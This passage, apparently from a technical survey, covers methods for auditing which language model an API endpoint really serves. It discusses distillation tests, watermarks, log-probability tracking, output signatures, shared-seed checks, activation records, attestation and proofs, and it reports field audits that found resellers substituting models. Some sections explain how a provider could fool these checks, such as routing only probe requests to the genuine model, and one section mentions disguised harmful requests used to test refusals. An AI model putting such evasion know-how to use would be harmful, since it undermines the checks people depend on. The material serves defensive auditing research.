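The checkpoint test needs the suspect's probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and few commercial endpoints provide these. DistillTrace, a method from Huang and colleagues, needs only text from the suspect. The teacher's owner asks the suspect ordinary questions and uses the teacher to score the replies.

The teacher's score for an answer is the average of log(p/(1 − p)) over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the teacher gives each token. Several unrelated models answer the same questions, and the auditor subtracts their average score from the suspect's. This removes the effect of easy questions, on which the teacher gives almost any competent answer a high probability.

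With 200 questions and four comparison models, DistillTrace had an AUROC of 0.85 on the 64 students. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 33% of them. The detection rate fell to 12% when the students ran under different system prompts and to 10% when their sampling settings changed. The owner also has to choose questions close to the ones used for distillation. The audit costs less than a dollar, so it could serve as a first screen.

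This method's null hypothesis is that the suspect fits the teacher no better than the average comparison model does. An independent model can easily fit a little better than average, perhaps because it shares more training data with the teacher. With enough questions, the test will reject the null hypothesis for that model too, so the p-value is not the probability of an innocent match.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, supply the missing comparison by training one group of models on the teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers to the questions. The spread of scores in the second group shows how well an independently trained model might predict the teacher's text. In one small test with a Qwen2.5 7B teacher and Llama 3.2 3B suspects, the method detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level. The accuracy of its p-values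 depends on how well the auditor can guess the training methods of a developer who hadn't copied the teacher.

### Planting a mark for the student to learn

A teacher model's owner can watermark its text before a student trains on it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scheme in which a secret key and the last two tokens determine a "green" half of the vocabulary. The software raises the scores of green tokens before sampling each token. A student trained on the text learns a weaker version of the same preference.

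To test a suspect, the owner collects its next tokens after n different contexts and computes the green share g. If the suspect never learned from marked text, g should be near one half, and the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − ½)²).

A green share of 52% over 1,000 contexts gives a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence, while the same share over 10,000 contexts gives 0.0003.

This control is stronger than a panel of comparison models because the owner drew the key at random. Two models may share a base, a corpus or a tendency to use certain phrases, but nothing would lead an unexposed model to favour the particular half of the vocabulary that the key selected.

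The cost is that the teacher sometimes has to choose a worse word. Xu and colleagues reduce it with antidistillation fingerprinting, which concentrates the change on tokens that a student is likely to learn. They run a small proxy model beside the teacher to stand in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives token t the probability qₜ, and all green tokens together the probability L, the adjustment to the token's score is proportional to

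qₜ · (1 − L) for a green token, and −qₜ · L for any other token.

Suppose the toy probabilities come from the proxy, and "the" and "that" are green. Then L = 0.41, and the adjustments are +0.19 for "the" and +0.05 for "that". An ordinary green-list watermark would raise both equally, even though "that" is a much less natural choice. "All", which is the most likely token but not green, gets an adjustment of −0.18.

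Xu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The owner saw only the student's sampled tokens, not its training data. At about the same teacher accuracy, the new method detected 55% of students and the ordinary watermark detected 24%. Neither flagged any of 100 control students, which differed only in having learned from the same teacher without a mark. With 100 controls, a false-alarm rate of up to 3% is still possible.

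At this setting the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a much weaker mark. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers they send to accounts they already suspect. The student's training data may then also contain unmarked answers, and detection weakened steadily as the marked share fell.

### A watermark without the quality cost

Chang and colleagues mostly use watermarks that preserve the teacher's probabilities, like the undetectable ones described earlier, so watermarking should not make individual answers worse. According to the paper, Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026.

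An older test checks the suspect's text for the watermark's favoured tokens. The new test, WM-Basin, looks for the effect of such text on training.

1. Ask the suspect about 1,900 questions from the field in which the owner suspects copying.
2. Generate teacher answers to 512 other questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used.
3. For each collection of text, use a small fixed model to compute the change in its weights that would make the text more likely.
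4. Remove the directions of change that ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common, since these mostly reflect the task and the format.
5. Rank the keys by how closely their remaining change points in the same direction as the suspect's.

If the real key ranks first among the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. Shared subject matter and style affect every key alike, so for a suspect that never learned from marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. The owner has to generate about half a million teacher answers, but can reuse them for every suspect in that field.

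At a threshold of 0.001, WM-Basin detected 79% of 1,200 students and the older test detected 29% when the watermark depended on only one preceding token. With three preceding tokens, WM-Basin detected 45% and the older test 1.3%. The students included Llama and Qwen models of many sizes, so detection didn't require a shared base model. None of the 50 students trained on the teacher's unwatermarked text was flagged.

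Most of the students that WM-Basin missed had learned little mathematics, so a rival who wants the teacher's ability may be unlikely to avoid the watermark by accident. Collecting the teacher's answers at a low temperature defeated the older test much more often than it defeated WM-Basin. At temperature 0.5, with the one-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate, WM-Basin still caught every student, while the older test caught 7%.

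Detection works only if the owner asks about the right subject. The next table gives detection rates for 100 students trained on one collection of mathematics problems, again with the one-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Questions put to the student | WM-Basin | Older token test |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 100% | 49% |
| MATH | 74% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 14% | 13% |
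| Code | 5% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |

A student must also be trained on a good deal of watermarked text before detection works. With the three-token watermark, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training answers were watermarked, and passed 90% once three-quarters were.

Compressing the student to eight bits or training it further by reinforcement learning barely affected detection. Fine-tuning on other text weakened it much more. After students of the one-token watermark were trained further on general reasoning text, WM-Basin caught 1% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 15% for the older test. The students' mathematics scores rose during this training. A company that distils a competitor's model is likely to fine-tune the student further for its own reasons, so a negative result is weak evidence that no copying took place.

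### When resemblance is not copying

Apart from the keyed marks, these methods start from a resemblance between suspect and teacher, which can have causes other than copying, such as a common base model. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of image-and-text models that different developers had built on the same or similar language models. For example, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B both use Qwen3 8B. LLMmap gave every pair a similarity above 0.99, even though neither model in a pair was a copy of the other.

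Public synthetic data makes test results harder to interpret, because anyone can download large collections of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and train on them without sending R1 a request. s1.1-32B, one of the seven public models in the checkpoint test, was trained on such data. A test that names R1 as its teacher correctly identifies the source of the text, but doesn't show who collected it or whether they broke any terms of service. Similarly, if a customer publishes watermarked answers and a rival's web crawl picks them up, the rival's model could acquire the watermark without any wrongdoing by the rival, though a few stray pages would probably leave too little of it to detect.

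A third model may also have taught both the student and its apparent teacher. Rawat and colleagues tried their test on GPT-OSS 120B, using the much older GPT-2 XL as the checkpoint because no closer relative was available. DeepSeek R1 and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ ranked highest as possible teachers. But other results in the same paper suggest that both may carry traces of OpenAI's o1, which is a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS too. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so the test would underrate o1 even if it were the common source. Rawat and colleagues treat the result as highly uncertain.

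Models also become more alike because they learn from the same web pages and because good answers have a lot in common. For example, two correct solutions to an equation may share most of their steps. Testing each of these explanations requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause of the resemblance | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Common base | Other models built on that base without the teacher's answers |
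| Shared web data | Independent models from the same period with similar training data |
| A third model taught both | Known students of that third model |
| Ordinary further training | The suspect's earlier checkpoint, fine-tuned on similar questions with answers from people |
| Good answers look alike | Unrelated models with similar benchmark scores |
| Public data containing the teacher's answers | None; only training records can settle it |

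The suspect has to resemble the teacher more than every comparison model does, on questions the auditor chose before seeing the scores. With m comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), reached when the suspect ranks first, so significance at the 5% level requires at least 19 comparison models. The calculation also treats the suspect as a random draw from the same group as the comparison models. That assumption holds for decoy keys, which all come from the same random process, but not for companies' models, because each developer chooses its own base, data and training method. An honest developer may have made choices unlike those behind any of the comparison models.

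## Evidence beyond text: log-probabilities, shared seeds, attestation and proofs

A provider can make an audit much easier by releasing more than text. Some providers already return log-probabilities. A provider could also let customers fix the random numbers used in sampling, send short records of the model's internal values, run the model on hardware that signs a description of what it loaded, or prove the computation mathematically.

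### Log-probabilities

A log-probability shows how likely the model was to produce a token, which an auditor who sees only sampled tokens has to estimate by counting. Suppose an update raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 44.5%. By the earlier formula, an auditor who counts answers needs about 107,000 of them to keep both error rates at 5%. The same update raises the log-probability of "all" by 0.011. Repeated readings of the log-probability vary because rounding errors depend on which other requests the processor is handling. If their standard deviation is 0.05, about 210 readings are enough to achieve the same error rates.

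Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use such readings to monitor an endpoint.

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Repeat this ten times, and do the same at a later date.
2. Average each candidate's log-probability on each date. If a reply omits a candidate, use the lowest value in that reply.
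3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences over all candidates.
4. Compare the result with the values that a permutation test gives when it shuffles the dates.

On 290 altered copies of five open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the MMD equality test and 0.878 for a comparison of scores on 100 algebra questions. A year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with this method, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra questions. This method reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, while the MMD test detected removal only when half the weights were gone. Low-rank fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, because it changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

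Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They contacted four providers, none of which confirmed any of these changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. A provider could also recognise a steady stream of requests for "x", and can block such requests without meaning to evade an audit. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

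### A signature in the final layer

Log-probabilities can also show which model's final layer produced them. That layer turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers in its hidden state and 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. They satisfy fixed linear relations that depend on the layer's weights.

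Suppose a tiny model has the hidden state (a, b) and gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" the scores a, 0, a + b and b. At temperature 1, whatever the prompt,

P(all) / P(the) = P(your) / P(that).

The toy distribution from the earlier examples can't come from this model, because 0.44/0.33 is 1.33 and 0.15/0.08 is 1.88.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proposed using these relations as a signature to audit models and detect some model updates. However, anyone who collects about d full sets of scores can work out the relations and make up scores that satisfy them.

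Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) also describe a stricter constraint in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Nearly all models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, which puts it on a sphere. The final layer stretches the sphere into an ellipse in d dimensions. In the tiny model, this might add the condition a² + b² = 1. The auditor reverses the final layer and checks the length of the result. In a test on four open models, each model's outputs fitted its own ellipse better than any other model's by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

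To forge this signature by known methods, an outsider has to reconstruct the ellipse, which takes about d²/2 outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years, they estimate by extrapolating from much smaller cases, though they can't rule out a shortcut.

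*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses the order in which a model ranks tokens as a signature. It proves that recovering parameters that reproduce this signature is at least as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. But it is not known for either signature whether a forger could fake outputs without recovering the parameters.

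These results protect closed models against outsiders, but a provider of an open model has the final layer and can attach it to a cheaper network. For a closed model, the developer would have to share the ellipse with a trusted third party before anyone could check a reseller. The signature also covers only the final layer, so it can't rule out changes to earlier layers.

Few services return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues queried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter in 2025. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, each for 5 to 20 candidate tokens. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the same year that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer them. Unless they meant the fuller access that their signature needs, the OpenRouter count contradicts this, because the 164 endpoints include every available xAI model.

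### Recomputing an answer from a shared seed

An honest endpoint can normally return many different answers to the same prompt. If the customer sets the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, the endpoint should return almost the same answer every time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents Token-DiFR, a method that checks whether it does.

Most serving programs sample each token by drawing a random number gᵢ for each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest uᵢ + T·gᵢ, where uᵢ is the candidate's score and T is the temperature. A verifier with the weights, the seed and the sampling code can repeat this calculation.

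1. Run the prompt and the finished answer through the reference in a single pass.
2. At each position, add the same random numbers and find the token with the highest total.
3. Record how far the returned token's total falls short of that maximum. Cap very large gaps.
4. Average the gaps, and flag the endpoint if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs on different hardware.

In the toy example at T = 1, the logarithms of the four probabilities can serve as scores. If the random numbers are 0.10, 0.38, 0.20 and −0.40, the totals are −0.72 for "all", −0.73 for "the", −1.70 for "your" and −2.93 for "that", so the verifier expects "all". If the endpoint returned "the", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. The gap for "that" is 2.2.

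In the experiments, over 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected four-bit copies within 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999 over false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Detecting eight-bit compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A dishonest provider could defeat a simpler test of average surprise by adjusting the sampling temperature, but this did not work against Token-DiFR. By the same logic, a shared seed would expose the undetectable watermark described earlier, because the watermark takes its random numbers from a secret key rather than from the seed.

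The verifier still has to decide which differences to count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues left one common implementation out of the main honest group because it deviated about as much as the compressed memory did. Even without that implementation, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish temperature 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest group covered several types of hardware, though it could when the provider and the verifier used matching hardware.

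Customers can use the method today at temperature zero, where the model generates text without random numbers, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting. For requests at other temperatures, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. The verifier also needs the weights, so outsiders can't check a closed model this way.

### Records of the model's internal values

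A provider can also send a short record of the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last hidden state every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs small ones more. The method encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the record takes 258 bytes instead of 262,000.

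The verifier runs the prompt and answer through the reference and compares the values. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| What differed from the verifier's run | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
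|---|---|
| Only the hardware or software | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid discussing poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests. They chose the thresholds after looking at the same kind of data, but the exact choice probably mattered little because the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. Eight-bit copies are harder to detect because they differ much less from the original. Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the whole hidden state by random projection instead of keeping its largest values. It detected four-bit copies from two tokens.

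Activation records don't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the genuine model once over the finished text, and send valid records. This could save money, because Karvonen and colleagues say that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. They argue that the provider would save nothing, since it still has to run the genuine model, but that run would often be much faster than generating the answer. Checking the tokens against a shared seed as well would detect the substitution.

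*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work while training a reasoning model on computers the project didn't control. TOPLOC could check work up to 100 times as fast as the computers produced it, and checking only a random sample could save more. The project rewarded the computers' operators for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and they didn't know in advance which answers it would check.

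### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there, a short string that changes if any part of the software changes. It signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The software can add a hash of the model's weights. In a procedure called attestation, customers check the signature and compare the hashes with published ones. Nvidia offers attestation on its Hopper and Blackwell processors.

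Cai and colleagues, whose experiments showed how easily text-based tests fail, consider trusted hardware the most robust defence against substitution and evasion. It doesn't depend on detecting a difference in the answers, and it can be used with closed models because the customer sees only a hash of the weights.

They measured the overhead for Llama-3 8B on one H100 processor. With one request at a time, speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to a busy provider's load, it fell from 971 to 943, or about 3%. The delay before the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. The overhead might be different for a large model spread over many processors.

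The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer, and someone has to confirm that the published hashes belong to the claimed model and to software that does what the provider says. The encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area. Otherwise, the provider could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip maker. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical design. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from all the weights, so that it can't later use other weights without detection. For each answer, the provider commits to the values passing between layers and proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. The customer checks every layer's proof and the links between them, without learning the weights or the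 intermediate values.

Unlike an output test, this proof is tied to the specific weights. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function but would have different commitments. The proved calculation differs slightly from the usual one because it replaces some functions with lookup tables. In Wang's tests, this changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.0001.

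Proving is very slow. On a single CPU, one transformer block with a hidden state of 128 numbers took 94 seconds. Wang projects about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, or about 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors working in parallel. The design is for audits and high-stakes decisions, not live chat. For a larger model, Llama-2 13B, Karvonen and colleagues put the proving time of the older system zkLLM at 803 seconds per pass, or 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. (Ong and colleagues list the same 803 seconds as checking time.)

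*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. The provider commits to every activation. The customer picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the claimed model's weights and the values feeding into it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated values would work less well because discrepancies between models tend to appear only in later layers.

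The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof because it covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the claimed model, so a good quantised copy might pass. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2 7B, the path check caught the substitutes, and several attempts to forge a consistent set of activations failed. The method also reveals the values it checks, which a developer may want to keep secret.

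### What the proved computation leaves out

A proof that the claimed weights produced some scores doesn't show that the customer's request alone produced the answer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI's Grok ran on X with an improperly modified system prompt three times in 2025. A proof about Grok's weights would still have been valid each time. TOPLOC detected hidden prompts because the verifier recomputed the answer from the prompt it had sent. In Wang's design, the provider can keep the input private, in which case the auditor learns only that the model ran on some committed input. The proved output is also a list of scores, and choosing a token from them is a separate step.

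A filter can replace or block the answer after the proved computation ends, and a router can decide which requests reach the proved model. If customers ask for proofs only occasionally, the provider can send those requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one, just as it can with recognised probes. Preventing this requires the provider to commit to every answer before it learns which ones the customer will check.

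Trusted hardware can measure the system prompt, filter and router if the provider runs them inside the protected area. The provider then has to publish them or ask customers to accept hashes of components they can't inspect. Customers couldn't read a secret system prompt from its hash, but they could see when the prompt changed.

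## Field audits: what commercial endpoints serve

An auditor of a live service can't see which model replied, so nobody can check the audit's accuracy as the researchers did in their experiments. The audit may flag an endpoint that serves the advertised model or pass one that doesn't.

### Llama endpoints in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their MMD equality test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's text with text from Meta's published weights, run at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. All endpoints received Wikipedia fragments, and those serving the 8B models also received programming tasks and general instructions. The researchers repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed if at least half the repeats rejected both precisions at the 1% level.

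Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference's, which could mean that it ignored the requested temperature. On the Wikipedia fragments, its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Either a different model or heavily altered settings could produce a distance that large.

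Only two companies disclosed changes that could affect outputs. Fireworks AI said it reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together AI said it quantised models. Together AI's endpoints still all passed, but a pass is weak evidence of full precision because the audit compared characters instead of tokens, which makes small changes harder to detect. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The team shared nothing with any provider before publication, so the paper contains no explanations from the companies it flagged.

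### Unofficial resellers

Companies that host Llama can download the weights, but a reseller of a closed model such as GPT-5 has to get every answer from the developer, directly or through someone else. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer such models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no traceable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

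Between September and December 2025, one audit used LLMmap, the fingerprint based on eight fixed queries, to test eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Model on sale | Nearest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | H |
| DeepSeek Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
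| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | A, H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3 0324 | A |

The first four rows, which cover six endpoints, describe substitutions that would save the seller money. The other five matches are harder to explain as cheating. A seller gains nothing by supplying GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5 mini, so some of these may be identification errors.

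LLMmap's identification of the two GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4 9B is doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues note that one would expect a much larger gap from a model with 9 billion parameters. LLMmap may have detected a real difference but named the wrong model, as closed-set methods do when the true model is missing from their list.

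The equality test mostly agreed with the fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It rejected all 11 endpoints with mismatched fingerprints on at least one of the two sets, but also 6 of the 13 with matching fingerprints. Both methods missed a severe problem with Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40 points below the official version on AIME 2025 although its fingerprint matched and it passed the equality test on the same problems.

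Gemini 2.5 Flash also matched its fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, fell from 84% on Google's service to about 37% on each of the three. On a legal reasoning task it lost 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, but they did not test this. The near-identical losses suggest a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting in shared software. Eleven of the 17 services use open-source reselling software, mainly one program and its derivative.

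Refusals changed too, though not always in the same direction. The researchers sent disguised harmful requests and had another model score how harmful the replies were. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 on the resellers, so a safety study that used a reseller would have understated the official model's risk. Under another attack, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 on the official service and 0.04 on service A.

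Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers, because a warning could have led them to change the endpoints. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was written.

In 2026, Fang and colleagues audited similar services with KBF, which checks whether an endpoint gives the same answers as the reference to obscure factual questions. KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six unnamed platforms, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven offered Claude models. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers from the reference on 48% of questions, while the reference's own answers differed between runs on 4.3%. All six GPT-5.4 endpoints passed.

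Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. KBF flagged five of the cheaper versions and one of the more expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and lost accuracy, but they compared only 24 endpoints, which served different models from different sellers. Comparing two prices for one model on one platform removes much of that variation.

### Gateways and their bills

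In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, written for the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference, Lin, Wan and colleagues examined ten unnamed commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through one interface. They asked each endpoint 55 questions, five times each, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer came from the claimed model.

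For GPT-5, the classifier accepted 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service. The nine gateways that offered the model ranged from 13% to 97%, and three were below half. One of those three scored 48%. If a substitute's answers never passed as GPT-5's and nothing else had changed, the implied substitution rate would be

ρ = 1 − 0.48/0.97 ≈ 0.5.

The second condition is doubtful, because the classifier relies partly on answer length and formatting, which a hidden system prompt could change on every request. Lin and colleagues measured its accuracy only on the developers' own services, so its false-alarm rate on a gateway that serves the model it advertises is unknown.

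They also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a name and a preference. The official GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks, while one gateway's version passed six. The gateway could have served a weaker model, or it could have silently dropped the start of long conversations to save tokens.

A correct bill is little assurance that a gateway serves the right model. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, including the one with the lowest score for GPT-5. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. At the gateway that overcharged by 62.8%, the classifier still accepted at least 90% of the answers for each of the three models compared.

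### OpenRouter in October 2026

OpenRouter normally chooses which host answers a request for an open model. On 2 October 2026, Parikh instead directed requests to each host in turn and asked all 96 one-word questions four times. The audit cost $7.20 and produced usable answers from 96 endpoints for 13 models. For 92 of the endpoints, the claimed model was the best match among the 94 profiles.

A second test compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and flagged 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches. The remaining 18 still resembled the claimed model more than any other model. Reasoning settings explain some of these differences. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, one reasoned on 38% of requests, and three never reasoned.

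Parikh had built the profiles through OpenRouter's default routing, so a dishonest host's answers could have contaminated them. Parikh therefore rebuilt each claimed model's profile from hosts that had matched it. The four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 other endpoints that Parikh could recheck still matched.

The 92 matches don't prove that all 92 providers were honest. A provider that used another model for a tenth of requests would probably still match the claimed model, because nine in ten answers would still come from it.

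| Claimed model | Nearest match | Rank of claimed model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 of 94 | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

### The billed-token check

Parikh used the token counts that services report for billing to investigate the mismatches. The auditor sends messages of different lengths to several hosts of one model and treats the most common count for each message as normal. As in the Ox Alpha case, the same surplus on every message suggests a hidden prompt, while a surplus that varies suggests a different tokenizer.

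Parikh sent three messages to the suspect Maverick endpoint, to other Maverick hosts and to hosts of Gemma 4.

| Message | Other Maverick hosts | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Quote your instructions | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Your name and maker | 21 | 24 | 24 |

The token counts exceeded Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3, so a fixed hidden prompt can't explain the difference, and they matched Gemma 4's on every message. The endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while both Maverick hosts in the comparison named Llama and Meta every time. Self-reported names are poor evidence alone, but here the fingerprint and the token counts also indicate Gemma 4.

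Customers who let OpenRouter choose the host were also affected. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick came back with Gemma 4's token counts.

Parikh reported the finding to the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official eight-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

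Nineteen of 95 endpoints reported more tokens than their peers, but 15 of those 19 still matched the claimed model, so substitution did not explain most of the surpluses. Comparing token counts also fails to detect a substitution when the two models share a tokenizer, and it misses added text that isn't billed. Five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the current date although the bill covered only the question. By contrast, a one-line question billed as 12 tokens on GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Either xAI or OpenRouter could have added the extra text.

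The token-count survey by Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints departed from the official chat format. It could also detect a departure that all hosts share. Parikh's survey could not, because it compared hosts only with one another, and it counted only surpluses. Neither survey can confirm what the providers added, because providers don't disclose their system prompts.

### The other three mismatches

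The Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 tokens more than its peers, but only one more when Parikh supplied a system prompt. This suggests that the provider had a default prompt, which the caller's prompt replaced. The endpoint still matched the older Kimi K2, but it answered without reasoning, unlike its peers. When Parikh switched reasoning off at the other hosts, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The provider was therefore probably serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, although Kimi K2 would have given the same answers.

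In two of three runs, Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 came closest to Mistral Small 2603, a newer release with the same tokenizer. Mistral may have been serving the newer release under the older name, or a fixed 12-token addition may have changed Mistral Small 3.2's answers.

The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint first matched Qwen 3.8 27B and then, in two later runs, Grok 4.5. It used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on questions about the date and its instructions, while a peer endpoint used at most 485. Its reasoning once included the sentence "You are a large language model, trained by Google". But models sometimes make up instructions, and the endpoint's token counts fit those from DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a constant 79. Parikh thinks it more likely than not that the weights aren't the claimed ones, but could not identify the model.

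### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Endpoints | What counted as a flag | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, from nine hosts of Llama | Any detectable difference from Meta's weights | 35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, from three resellers | Another model is the nearest match | 46% |
| Fang and colleagues | 28, from six relay platforms | Too many different factual answers | 25% |
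| Wang and colleagues | 75, on OpenRouter | Input departs from the official chat format | 44% |
| Parikh, fingerprint | 96, on OpenRouter | Another model is the nearest match | 4% |
| Parikh, peer test | 96, on OpenRouter | Any detectable difference from other hosts | 23% |

Parikh's rate rises from 4% to 23% on the same answers when the test looks for any difference instead of a different nearest model. The 35% in the Llama audit is closer in kind to the 23%, so it does not mean that a third of those endpoints served another model.

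Zhang and colleagues and Parikh both checked whether an endpoint's fingerprint was closest to a model other than the one advertised, but one found a rate more than ten times the other's. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how often models are swapped, because a reseller that replaces GPT-5 with a small open model avoids paying for GPT-5, while a host of an open model already has free access to the weights. Some of it may come from fingerprinting errors. Zhang and colleagues estimated LLMmap's false-alarm rate at 3%, using three honest endpoints they had set up themselves, but when Fang and colleagues tested LLMmap on 16 honest commercial endpoints, it wrongly flagged five.

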